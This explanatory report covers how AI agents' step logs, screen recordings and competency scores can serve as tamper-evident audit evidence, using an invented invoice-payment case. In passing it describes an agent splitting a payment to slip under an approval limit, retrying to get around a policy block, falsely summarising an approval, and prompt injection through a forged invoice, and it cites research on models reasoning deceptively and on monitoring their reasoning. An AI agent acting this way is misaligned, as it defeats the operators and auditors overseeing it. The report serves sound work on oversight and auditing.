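# Step logs, screen recordings and competency scores as tamper-evident audit evidence for AI agents

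## What turns a log into audit evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. Organisations use agents to send email, edit files and pay bills, and eventually an auditor has to check whether an agent did what its owner promised. The auditor usually did not watch the agent work, so they depend on records: a step-by-step text log, sometimes a screen recording, and sometimes scores that a reviewer gave the run afterwards.

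Step logs, screen recordings and competency scores are audit evidence if someone who was not present can use them to test a stated claim about the agent. Many logs that work well for engineers don't meet this standard. Cryptography can make a record tamper-evident, which means that later changes are still possible but can be detected. A cryptographic check can confirm that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true.

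### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A small manufacturer pays its suppliers using a computer-use agent, which works through the screen by clicking and typing. The agent has its own login to a payment portal that the firm's bank runs. The portal rejects any payment above €5,000 from that login unless a person has approved it. On 6 October 2026 the agent deals with one invoice.

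1. It opens an email from a toolmaker and reads the attached invoice, number 4471, for €8,400.
2. It opens the payment portal and fills in the payee, the amount and the invoice number.
3. It submits the payment. The portal returns an error, because €8,400 is over the limit.
4. It sends the firm's finance manager a chat message asking for approval. She signs in to the portal under her own account, approves €8,400 to the toolmaker for invoice 4471, and replies that she has done so.
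5. It submits the payment again. The portal accepts it and displays a payment reference.

The firm is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and whose conduct an auditor may examine. The harness is the software between the model and the portal. It runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. Each numbered item is a step, which consists of one action by the agent, what the agent saw before it and what came back. The trajectory is the sequence of five steps as they happened, and the log is the stored text record of that sequence.

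### Why a debugging log falls short

Most harness logs exist for developers. A developer who wants to know why a run stalled can manage with one line recording that the portal returned an error and another recording that the retry worked. If a line is unclear, she can read the code or run the task again. An auditor reviewing the run two months later needs to know whether a person approved this amount to this payee before the money left, and those lines don't record that.

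*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the invoice one. An agent queries customer records and tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent tries again with different content and gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the query and the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. According to the paper, current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable phases, and only two of the approaches it surveyed gave any protection against undetected changes to the record. Similarly, if steps 3 and 4 were missing from the log for invoice 4471, it would show only that the agent read a bill and paid it.

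Nian and colleagues show that nobody can tell from a log whether an agent kept a rule if the field the rule depends on is missing from every step that could settle the question, however many other events the log contains. For example, a log might hold every mouse movement of 6 October but omit the amount that the finance manager approved, so it would look the same whether she approved €840 or some other amount.

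### What auditors already ask for

Accountants worked out most of the relevant distinctions long before there were AI agents. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out the general rules for auditing things other than past financial statements. Before accepting such a job, a practitioner has to establish that the criteria, meaning the benchmarks for the judgement, are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable, so a practitioner could not use "our agent handles payments responsibly" as a criterion, whatever the logs contain.

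The practitioner must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence. The IAASB lists reasons why evidence that should exist may be unavailable, among them a late appointment, a document retention policy, inadequate information systems and restrictions imposed by the responsible party. These reasons apply to agents too. If the manufacturer's harness deletes its logs after thirty days, an auditor whom the firm hires in December will not find October's. If the parties cannot fix such a gap, the practitioner must decline the job as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it.

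If the records exist, auditors split the question of whether they are right into separate assertions. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, distinguishes occurrence, completeness and accuracy in *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020), the British edition of an international standard. Occurrence means that the recorded events took place, completeness means that every event that belonged in the record is there, and accuracy means that the amounts and other details are right. For the manufacturer, occurrence means that the payment in the log happened, and completeness means that the agent made no payments that the log does not show.

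Auditors need separate tests for occurrence and completeness. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the companion standard on audit evidence, illustrates this with unpaid bills. An auditor can check the debts in a firm's books to find out whether it has overstated what it owes. Those debts don't show whether the firm has understated what it owes, so for that the auditor checks later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. With an agent, the auditor tests occurrence by looking for each logged payment in the bank's records, and completeness by checking that every payment the bank recorded is in the log. Neither test is possible with the log alone.

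The same standard requires auditors who use information produced by the audited organisation to seek evidence, as the circumstances require, that it is accurate and complete. It treats independent outside sources as generally more reliable, except where the source may not know about the matter in question. For example, the bank can confirm that €8,400 left the account, but not which email prompted the agent to send it.

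These standards on assertions and evidence govern audits of financial statements. They apply to an agent's log only by analogy, and nobody is required to follow them there. They are also under revision. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) includes a new definition of audit evidence, with comments due by 15 December 2026. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard setter, summarises the central idea, which is that information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied procedures to it. Auditors, who today need only consider the information's reliability, would have to evaluate it, looking at attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. On that view, a log is at best a good candidate for audit evidence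 when the harness writes it.

### The auditable claim

Audit procedures need a claim to test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts the preconditions of an assurance engagement to statements about agents. A claim is auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required, and a decision rule. The auditor must be able to obtain those records from named writers, and the parties must settle all of these terms before they reach a verdict.

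The manufacturer might well claim in a brochure that "a person approved every payment". But the portal lets the agent make payments of up to €5,000 with nobody involved, so either the claim is false or the firm means something narrower. The table gives a narrower version that an auditor can check.

| Element | Entry for the invented firm |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Payment policy, version 2: for each invoice over €5,000, a person signed in to the portal must approve the payee, invoice number and total before any money leaves. Several payments towards one invoice count together. |
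| Actions and period | Every payment towards such an invoice that the agent made through the portal, 1–31 October 2026 |
| Records and writers | Log (written by the harness, supplied by the firm); payment list and approval register (written by the portal, supplied by the bank); invoices (written by the suppliers, kept on the firm's mail server) |
| Decision rule | One payment in scope with no matching earlier approval in a complete register contradicts the claim. Support requires a complete list of the payments in scope and a matching approval for each. Otherwise the claim is undecidable. |

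The sentence about several payments is there because an agent's obvious way around a €5,000 limit is to pay €4,200 twice.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted when the records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. It is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

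For invoice 4471, the log, the payment list and the approval register show the same payee and amount, and the approval came before the payment. That settles one payment, but the claim about October stays open until the auditor has matched all the others. Now suppose the bank's list also shows that the agent paid an invoice for €6,100 on 14 October. The harness logged a click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the register contains no approval, and it is complete for the whole period in which someone could have given one. The missing approval contradicts the claim, because the policy requires an approval in the portal and the click was not one. Zhao's worked case, about an agent that emails documents, depends on the same distinction.

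If the bank had lost the relevant part of its register, the auditor would find no approval for the €6,100 but could not call the payment a violation, because the finance manager might have given an approval whose record was lost. The payment would be undecidable, and the lost register would be a separate finding. A payment from a login that the agent shares with a bookkeeper would also be undecidable until another record showed which of them made it.

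A single bad payment can refute the claim, while supporting it requires a complete record of the month. Operators want to advertise a verdict of support, but even that verdict is limited. The register shows only that somebody signed in under the finance manager's account and approved a payment, and none of these records can show whether she read the invoice.

Zhao offers the definition as a working method and has not tested it. The records in the email case are made up for teaching, and no agent ran. The method also leaves out sampling, the auditor's independence and materiality, which is how large an error must be before it matters. Under the strict rule, one missed approval among ten thousand contradicts the claim, whereas a financial auditor would ask whether the error matters. The strict rule seems fair for a claim containing the word "every", and an operator who finds it harsh can make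 a weaker claim. Operators cannot rely on legal logging duties to identify the records they need, since, as Zhao points out, the logging article of the EU's AI Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

### Unchanged, complete, true, and written by whom

Vendors often call their logs tamper-proof, a term that combines several properties that can fail separately. Integrity means that a record has not changed since it was written. Completeness means that the record includes everything that happened within its stated scope. Truth means that events happened as the record states, which covers what accountants call occurrence and accuracy.

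If the harness crashes just after a payment of €7,000 and never writes the entry, the log is incomplete, even though every line in it is original and correct. If the finance manager replies "will look at this later", the agent summarises this as "approval received", and the harness stores that summary, the entry is false, even though no step is missing and nobody has altered the log. A correction can also undermine a log's integrity. When a bookkeeper notices that the log gives an amount as €840 where the invoice has €8,400 and corrects it by hand, the log becomes accurate but loses its integrity, and an auditor who detects the edit will reasonably want to know what else the bookkeeper changed.

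How far an auditor can rely on a record depends on who wrote it. The manufacturer controls its harness, so a log from that harness is the firm's own account of its conduct, even if the log is generated automatically. Zhao requires named writers for this reason, and proves, under an explicit model, that no protection of an operator's own entries can rule out an action the operator never recorded. The bank's list is valuable because the firm doesn't control its writer, but it covers only what passed through the portal.

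### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes one digit of the bank account number on invoice 4471, the new hash looks nothing like the old one, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different invoice with the same hash. A hash can therefore tie a decision to a particular document. If the portal stored the invoice's hash with the finance manager's approval, an auditor could compare it with the hash of the file in the firm's archive to check whether that file is the invoice she approved. But anyone can compute a hash, so a person who can replace both the invoice and the stored hash can make them match, and the auditor's comparison won't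 reveal the change.

A digital signature also links the data to a signer. The signer has two mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Signing software combines the private key with the data, or more usually with a hash of the data, to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key was used to sign exactly this data, and the check fails if either the data or the signature has changed. The check doesn't show whether the data is true. It also identifies the key more directly than the person or machine that used it, and a thief may have copied the key. Even without a theft, a manufacturer that holds the private key its harness signs with can rewrite October's entries, sign the new version and give the auditor a log in which every signature is valid.

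## What the log entry for each step must contain

A valid signature on October's log won't help an auditor if the harness never recorded the amount that the finance manager approved, so deciding what each entry must contain has to come before protecting it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that stores eight fields for every action an agent takes. The table shows these fields for step 5 of the invoice run, when the agent submitted the €8,400 payment for the second time. For each field, the last column gives a question that an auditor cannot answer without it.

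| Field | Content for step 5 | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes paying the toolmaker €8,400 for invoice 4471 | Did the model ask for this payment, or did other software change it? |
| Policy evaluation | Approval rule for payments over €5,000, policy version 2, verdict "allow" | Which rule applied, and did anything check it? |
| Human approval | The finance manager's account, what she approved, and when | Did a person approve this payment before the money left? |
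| Execution | The exact values that the harness entered and submitted | What did the portal receive? |
| Effects | The portal's reply, with the payment reference | Did the payment go through? |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the email and the invoice; live portal, not a test version | Where did the payee and the amount come from? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software and its tools | Which software was running? |
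| Delegation provenance | "None": no other agent requested the payment | On whose behalf did the agent act? |

### What each field has to capture

Each entry must record both the intent, which is the action the model proposed, and the execution, which is the command the harness sent. The two match in most entries, but an error can make them differ. Suppose the model proposes paying an invoice for €12.50, and a faulty tool drops the decimal point and pays €1,250. The amount is below the portal's limit, so the payment goes through. An auditor can trace the error to the tool by comparing the two fields, but could easily blame the model if the log recorded only the execution.

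The policy field lists the checks that software ran on the proposed action, the result of each check and the version of the policy in force. The version matters because firms change their rules. If the manufacturer raises its limit from €5,000 to €10,000 in November, an auditor in December still needs to know that the €5,000 limit applied in October.

Bindschaedler and colleagues want the approval field to contain the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the approver saw. The prompt matters because a yes to "OK to pay the toolmaker?" would not have covered any particular amount. They also recommend a signature or token that ties the approver to this one action, because a name in a log doesn't prove that the person approved it.

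*The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), a proposed format for records of automated decisions, adds two conditions. The approver must be a human other than whoever proposed the action, and the name must come from a login or similar authentication rather than from the model's output. Clifford acknowledges that a reader can't confirm from the record that the name came from a login, though other logs can contradict a specific statement. Of the eight agent systems Clifford surveyed, five were built by other developers and either take actions or control whether actions go ahead. Four of those five did not record a named approver, and Clifford could not establish what the fifth did.

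In the manufacturer's case, the finance manager gives her approval in the portal, so the harness receives only a chat reply. The entry should therefore include the portal's approval number, which an auditor can look up in the bank's register.

The effects field should hold the portal's reply and the finance manager's chat reply verbatim, so that an auditor can catch a false summary by the agent, such as "approval received".

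The context provenance field matters most after a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a different account, an auditor needs to know which files the agent had read before it paid. The field can show that the agent had read the invoice, but not that the hidden instructions caused the payment.

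Code provenance covers the agent software, its tools and any add-on skills it had loaded. When one agent asks another to act, delegation provenance records the requesting agent's identity, a pointer to the request in that agent's log and the scope of the authority it passed on. The manufacturer's agent works alone, so its delegation field should contain "none", because a blank could also mean that the harness failed to record who made the request.

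### Versions, times and identifiers

The eight fields don't explicitly include the model version, the prompt or the tool schemas, and an auditor needs all of them to explain why a run went as it did. A tool schema describes to the model what a tool does and which arguments it takes. Suppose the payment tool's schema specifies amounts in cents, and a developer later changes it to euros. Without the old schema, an auditor cannot tell whether an entry of 840000 means €8,400 or €840,000.

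The engineering blog post *The Evidence Locker Your Agent Doesn't Keep* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends copying such settings into the log when the decision is made, instead of referring to them by an identifier. A reference to "prompt 12" works only while somebody keeps prompt 12, and configuration services retire old settings. Copying a long prompt into every entry would waste space, so a harness could store it once and put its hash in each entry, provided the firm keeps the stored copy as long as the log.

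An entry also needs the time of the event, which can differ from the time the harness wrote the entry. The mandatory timestamp in Clifford's format is the writing time. To tell whether the approval came before the payment, an auditor needs the event times, preferably from the portal. When an agent runs several tools at once, the order of the entries may not reflect cause and effect. The Flight Recorder numbers its entries in sequence and can mark which steps ran concurrently.

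Correlation identifiers link related entries. A session identifier groups the entries of one run, and a call identifier lets an auditor match a result to the call that produced it. The invoice number, approval number and payment reference connect the log to records elsewhere. Without these, an auditor would see a rejection, an approval and a payment but could not show that all three concerned the same €8,400. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that authorisation changes over time, so auditors must be able to follow it across interactions and organisations. Even in the invoice run, the agent lacked permission at step 3 but had it at step 5, and the evidence for the change is at the bank.

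### A test of structured fields

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether separate fields help someone investigate an incident. They generated synthetic logs with planted failures, then looked for answers to the same questions in structured entries, using field lookups, and in plain entries, using text search. They measured precision, the share of returned entries that were relevant.

In one scenario, a malicious document led an agent to take a destructive action. The text search for the safety check on that action returned 79 entries, of which one was correct (precision 0.013). When used to find out whether an agent had delegated the action, it returned 13 entries, again with one correct (precision 0.077). The field lookups had a precision of 1.0 on both questions.

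The design of the comparison favours the structured log, because the researchers planted the failures, wrote the questions and designed the fields that answer them, and their baseline was plain logging rather than a mature audit product. They acknowledge that the query software accounts for part of the gain. For both questions, the plain log contained the right entry, and a patient investigator would have found it. A more serious weakness of the plain log was that its entries had no links from one event to the next, so the text search scored zero on a further question that asked for the whole chain of events from the document to the harmful action.

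Structure adds little storage, increasing the average entry from 272 to 476 bytes. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, but only to measure logging overhead. Those runs contained no approvals or delegations, so the study includes no real-world test of the field that matters most for invoice 4471.

### Measuring how much of a run the log captures

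Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions:

- action recoverability: what happened
- lifecycle coverage: in what context it happened
- policy checkability: whether the log can settle if the agent complied
- responsibility attribution: who was responsible
- evidence integrity: whether the auditor can trust the record

Two metrics measure action recoverability. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of steps that left any trace in the log, and record fidelity (RF) is how complete the surviving entries are.

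ACR = policy-relevant steps with at least one recorded field ÷ all policy-relevant steps

RF = average, over the policy-relevant steps in the log, of (required fields recorded ÷ required fields)

Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) counts phases instead of steps. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind, such as an approval or a retry. A phase counts as observed if an auditor can infer from the log that it occurred and what kind it was.

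LPC = observed phases ÷ all phases

A companion metric, gap burden, adds up the length of the unobserved phases, either in steps or in time.

All five steps of the invoice run are relevant to the payment policy, and for each one an auditor needs the log to record the tool, its arguments, its result and the time.

| Step | Phase | Fields in the log | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Preparation | Tool, arguments, result, time | 4/4 |
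| 2. Fill in the form | Preparation | Tool, result, time | 3/4 |
| 3. Submit; portal rejects | First attempt | Tool, result, time | 3/4 |
| 4. Obtain approval | Approval | No entry | – |
| 5. Submit; portal accepts | Retry | Tool, time | 2/4 |

Four of the five steps appear, so ACR is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. RF is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.75. An auditor can recognise the preparation and the first attempt, but the approval is missing. The retry doesn't count as observed either, because the log omits the second submission's arguments and an auditor cannot tell whether it repeated the rejected payment or made a different one. LPC is therefore 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and the gap burden is two steps.

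RF excludes steps that have no entry, so losing a poor entry can raise the score. If the harness dropped its entry for step 5, RF would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, while ACR would fall to 0.6. This is a good reason to report both.

A bigger difficulty is that ACR and LPC depend on the true number of steps and phases. Researchers who stage a run know that number, but an auditor who has only this log sees four steps and needs another record to establish the true count. Nian and colleagues also note that a phase that never occurred can look the same as one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

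The log scores worse on the other dimensions. Policy checkability is the share of machine-checkable rules that can be decided from the log. The firm has one such rule, the payment policy, and it can't be decided from the log, so the score is 0. Responsibility attribution is the share of relevant steps for which the log preserves the whole chain of responsibility back to the person who started the task. If no entry names that person, this score is also 0. Evidence integrity has a four-level scale, from no protection to signed entries.

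In this framework, a run is auditable if each of these metrics meets a threshold that suits the deployment. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, and they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system this way.

### Why one missing field matters so much

The zero for policy checkability follows from the proposition mentioned in the first section. Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the log entries for the steps that bear on it together contain every field it requires. A rule is therefore undecidable if even one required field is missing from all of those entries.

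If a harness never records who gave an approval, its logs cannot show whether someone with the right authority approved each large payment, whether an employee approved their own expense claim, or whether two different people signed off on the largest invoices. Later analysis cannot recover the approver's name if it appears nowhere in the record. Before the agent runs, the firm therefore has to work out which fields it needs to check its rules.

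The proposition is arguably too strict about violations, because a single mismatch can establish a breach even when the log lacks other required fields. Suppose the log shows that the finance manager approved €840 for invoice 4471 and that the agent paid €8,400, but omits the payee. The payment broke the policy regardless of who received it. An auditor still needs every required field to confirm compliance.

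A log can have all the required fields and still not be enough to reach a verdict. Its "amount" field, for example, might record only the amount paid when the rule also depends on the amount approved. The firm should treat these as two separate fields.

### Solozobov's reconstructability metric

An average such as RF can hide the one gap that matters. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a metric designed to avoid this. It asks whether someone could reconstruct a decision from the log, and it covers eight properties:

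- the actions taken
- the permissions in force
- what a monitoring system saw
- the state of the policy
- who was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision under different conditions
- whether the evidence is enough for the specific claim
- whether the log has signs that the agent knew it was under test

The score for each property is the fraction of its required pieces of evidence that are in the log and tied to the decision. The headline score for a claim is the lowest score among the properties it depends on. A log with a perfect record of actions but no record of permissions would therefore score zero on a claim about approvals.

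Solozobov's released software is simpler than this design. It runs twelve checks on a log, scores each 1, 0.5 or 0 for present, partial or missing evidence, and averages the scores. Solozobov applied it to four existing logs and ran no new models.

| Log | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of a coding agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public log of a web-research agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
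| Log from Inspect, an evaluation harness, with a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Synthetic log, built as a well-documented example | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The two public logs have the same score but different gaps. The coding log does not identify any person or system that scored or monitored the run, while the research log's record of messages and tool calls is incomplete. An auditor would learn more from the list of gaps than from the score. All three real logs name a model, but none includes its exact version or the information needed to replay a decision under changed conditions.

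Solozobov also compared two synthetic logs of the same successful customer-service exchange about a bill. Adding the exact model version, the scorer, the monitor and its scores raised the result from 0.542 to 0.667. Only the log with these additions passed a release check that required the identity of a scorer or monitor.

These results show that the tool responds to differences in evidence, but four logs are too few to rank formats or products. Solozobov alone chose the required evidence, and nobody has validated the choice. Two of the twelve checks give credit for information from outside the log. The user supplies the purpose of the review, and the tool generates a statement of remaining uncertainty. Without those two checks, the coding log's score would fall from 0.458 to 0.35. The metric counts an element that doesn't apply as missing, so the manufacturer's agent would lose points for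 having no delegation to record. The score measures only whether the evidence is present, so a log containing false evidence could still score high.

### What existing formats require

A firm's logs may be unfit for an audit even if they follow a recognised format. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of treating a log's existence as proof that it is sufficient. Recognised formats differ widely in what they require.

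OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets software from different vendors report timed operations, known as spans, in a common form. Its conventions for generative AI are still changing. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and developers of existing software are supposed to keep the older version as the default. Two logs can therefore both follow the conventions and use different names for the same thing. For example, the database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider.

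The Agent Audit Trail (Sharif, 2026) was designed for audits, whereas Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, produces logs that document tests of AI models. Sharif submitted the Agent Audit Trail in March to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, and revised it in August. Both it and Clifford's Testimony Record are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents with no official standing.

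| Format | Required | Optional or missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | The name of the operation | Tool definitions are optional; the agent fields don't cover who authorised the agent |
| Agent Audit Trail (March version) | Agent and its version, session, time, action type and details, outcome, trust level, links to the previous entry | Model identifier and human override are optional; the format bans raw inputs and outputs |
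| Testimony Record | For a decision: action type, risk class, proposer, verdict, whether it ran. For a high-risk action that ran: a human approver | The beliefs behind a decision are optional; no required field for an amount or a payee |
| Inspect (the log that Solozobov scored, not a list of requirements) | The log had the task and dataset, messages and tool calls, scorer and errors | The exact model version was incomplete; it had no policy or replay notes |

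OpenTelemetry's older rules for agent spans require the operation name, and its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lists tool definitions as optional. The point about authorisation comes from a vendor's commentary, TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*. The existing fields for the agent's name and version help a developer find a faulty build, but they don't record who allowed the agent to act, which an auditor may want to know.

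None of these formats would settle the payment claim by default. An Agent Audit Trail entry for step 5 would show that the agent called the payment tool and include a hash of the payee and amount. An auditor could use the hash to confirm details that the firm supplied, but could not read those details from the log. Sharif allows firms to keep the raw data in a separate system but doesn't require it.

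The Agent Audit Trail also has an entry type for an agent's request for human help, but none for the person's answer. Its optional override field is for people who intervene in an action, so it is an awkward place to record that a manager simply agreed. In Sharif's example of a £500 transfer, the entry marked "approve" records the agent's own decision, which an auditor searching for approvals could easily mistake for a person's.

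The Testimony Record requires a human approver for any high-risk action that went ahead. But a record could meet the format's rules by showing only that the finance manager approved "a payment", with no amount or payee. The format permits extra fields, so the manufacturer could add both. Clifford reports that nobody else is known to have implemented the format.

In an earlier pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) checked whether seven properties of a decision could be recovered from one hand-made example in each of six formats. The action was recoverable in every example. Only the model's reasoning was missing from all six. The OpenTelemetry example scored 42.9%, because it also lacked the policy, the authorisation and the resulting state. The examples for Amazon's Bedrock Agents and OpenAI's agent software scored highest, at 85.7%. These scores give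 only a rough comparison of the formats, because each comes from a single artificial example and partly reflects how Solozobov built the examples and configured the tool.

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models generate reasoning before they act. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* (2026) argues that a log can record an agent's actions very well and contain nothing about the reasons for them. Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays an €8,400 invoice in two instalments of €4,200 without approval. The policy counts the payments together, so they are enough to establish the breach, but they don't show whether the agent split the bill to stay under the limit or because the supplier had asked for instalments. The agent's reasoning might mention an email from the supplier, which an auditor could then look for. The reason for the split would also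 affect what the firm needs to fix.

Solozobov quotes two studies that support keeping a model's reasoning in the log. Guan and colleagues (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning was more effective in practical settings than monitoring its actions alone. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found models explicitly discussing deceptive strategies in their reasoning, which is evidence that the deception was not accidental.

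Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the Flight Recorder because it varies between providers and model versions, which makes it an unstable basis for a log format. Reasoning also raises concerns about intellectual property and privacy, since the text might repeat a customer's bank details, for example. Some providers' contracts may also prohibit customers from logging it, even if an auditor wants it.

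The reasoning in the log may also not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what actually led to the action. *The Model Cannot Mark Its Own Work*, an opinion essay by petermccannstrain, describes an engineer who is about to approve an agent's run because its reasoning reads like the notes of a careful colleague. The essay offers no measurements, but the worry is reasonable because the same model produced the reasoning and the action, and nothing in the log independently confirms that the reasoning led to the action.

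An auditor can allow for this by treating incriminating and reassuring passages differently. If the reasoning contains a plan to split a payment to avoid the limit, that is a strong lead, though not proof. An assurance that the agent followed the policy is very weak evidence until another record confirms it.

The draft formats offer partial alternatives. Sharif's format includes an optional hash of the reasoning, which could later confirm that a text is the original, but only if somebody kept the text. In Clifford's format, a system lists its beliefs and the evidence for each one. The format allows an empty evidence list, because a system required to support every belief might invent evidence. For step 5, the agent could record its belief that the finance manager had approved the payment and cite the portal's approval number, which an auditor can check against the bank's register.

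On balance, a firm should keep the model's reasoning if its provider allows this. The firm should store the reasoning separately, restrict access to it, and label it as the model's own account. The payment claim should not depend on that account. Even if the model wrote "the finance manager has approved this", the auditor would still have to find her approval in the portal's records.

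## What screen recordings add and where they fall short

The manufacturer's agent works by clicking and typing, and a harness may log a click only as a position, such as x = 640, y = 512. Even if the entry is correct, an auditor may not be able to tell from it whether the agent pressed "Submit" or "Cancel". A picture of the screen at that moment would show which button was at that position.

### What pixels show and what they miss

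A clear screenshot can show an auditor which button was under the cursor, what the payment form contained and which warnings were on screen. Other records sometimes lack this information. For example, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a study of attacks that change the screen between an agent's observation and its click, reports that notification banners on a Linux desktop appear in screenshots but not in the system's list of open windows. A log that relied on that list would omit them.

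Many recorders also save the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons, fields and labels that applications provide for screen readers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that screenshots preserve visual relationships that the tree lacks, while a web page's underlying structure can reveal meaning that the pixels obscure. An auditor is therefore better off with both screenshots and page structure. For example, a screenshot would show a pop-up covering the amount field, and the page structure might hold the full payee name where a narrow column cuts it off.

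Much of what an agent does never appears on the screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the visible state of a desktop from the hidden state of its applications (such as the clipboard), its saved files and its running processes. Saving a document may change no pixels, or only one character in the title bar. Background network requests are invisible too. If the agent used the command line to email the invoice to a stranger while the portal was open, the recording would show only the portal.

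A recording also covers only one screen. The finance manager approved the €8,400 on her own computer, so a recording of the agent's desktop contains her chat reply but not the approval.

### A capture pipeline

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that captures people doing computer tasks to produce training data for agents. Much of the recorder's design also suits an audit.

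1. The recorder captures three streams at once: screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree.
2. Software merges the raw signals, which can number in the thousands for one task, into meaningful actions. Separate key presses become a line of text, for instance.
3. For each click, the software looks up the element at that position and extracts its label, so "click at 640, 512" can become "click on Submit".
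4. The software picks a still image from the video, called a keyframe, to go with each action, and adds a final one after the last action.

For clicks, Wang and colleagues take the keyframe from before the mouse started moving towards its target, because a cursor already resting on the button would reveal the answer to a model in training. An auditor needs the later frame, which shows the cursor on the button.

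The firm should also keep the raw signals, since merging them discards detail. It can leave out some events without harm, though. The recorder behind the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) saves only some mouse movements, and its developers checked that the remaining events were enough to replay the sessions accurately. The firm could run the same check on a test copy of its software.

With an agent, it also matters where the recorder is placed, because a harness might log a click that never reached the desktop, for example when the connection to a remote machine failed. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a wrapper around the software that controls the mouse and keyboard. The wrapper records the operations that reach the desktop, because the developers considered agents' own logs too unstable to replay from.

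### Matching frames to actions

Video players count time from the start of the recording, the harness uses its computer's clock, and the bank uses its own. To compare them, an auditor needs the clock time at which the recording started and the difference between the clocks:

time by the bank's clock = start of recording by the harness's clock + position in the video + (bank's clock − harness's clock)

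An auditor who overlooks a two-second difference may match a click to the wrong screen. The auditor can estimate the difference from an event that appears in both records, such as the payment. The bank's list gives the payment's time, and the video shows roughly when the reference appeared.

The log should also record how closely in time each frame matches its action. *Work2Skill* (2026), a system that learns from recordings of people at work, stores the video position of each action and each image, along with the gap between the two. In one example, a click on a calendar button and its frame are both at 3,908 milliseconds, so the gap is zero. Any other value means the match is approximate.

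An auditor needs one frame from before each action to see what the agent acted on, and one from after it to see the effect. According to *VeriCUA* (2026), datasets differ in whether the frame stored with an action shows the screen before or after it, so the format has to specify which. The error message in step 3 of the invoice run belongs in the "after" frame. An auditor who mistook that frame for the "before" frame would think the agent had pressed "Submit" with the error already on screen.

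The "after" frame can be captured before the screen shows the action's result. Pillai and colleagues made ten-frame-per-second recordings of people working, and took the last frame before and the first frame after a window of about one second around each action. Human reviewers kept only 1,550 of the 2,732 pairs, discarding those from which they could not confidently identify a single action. A slow page, an unrelated notification or a failed save can make a pair misleading. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for mapping phone apps that waits two seconds before it captures a screen, and longer if the page is still loading.

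Video can't replace the log of inputs. Pillai and colleagues asked eight AI models to work out what someone had done from two frames alone, and the best model reconstructed the exact keyboard command in only 46.4% of cases. In another test, the best model put three shuffled screenshots from one recording in the right order 65.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Newer models may do better, but no model can recover a shortcut that leaves the screen unchanged. The firm should therefore number and timestamp every frame instead of expecting a reviewer to reconstruct the sequence.

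### One screenshot per turn or continuous video

Many harnesses don't record video. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of agents as personal assistants. Its harness takes one screenshot per turn, or call to the model. A single turn can include several clicks or key presses and a shell command, so the screenshot may show only their combined result. Claude models issued one action per turn in these tests, so the problem affected the other agents more.

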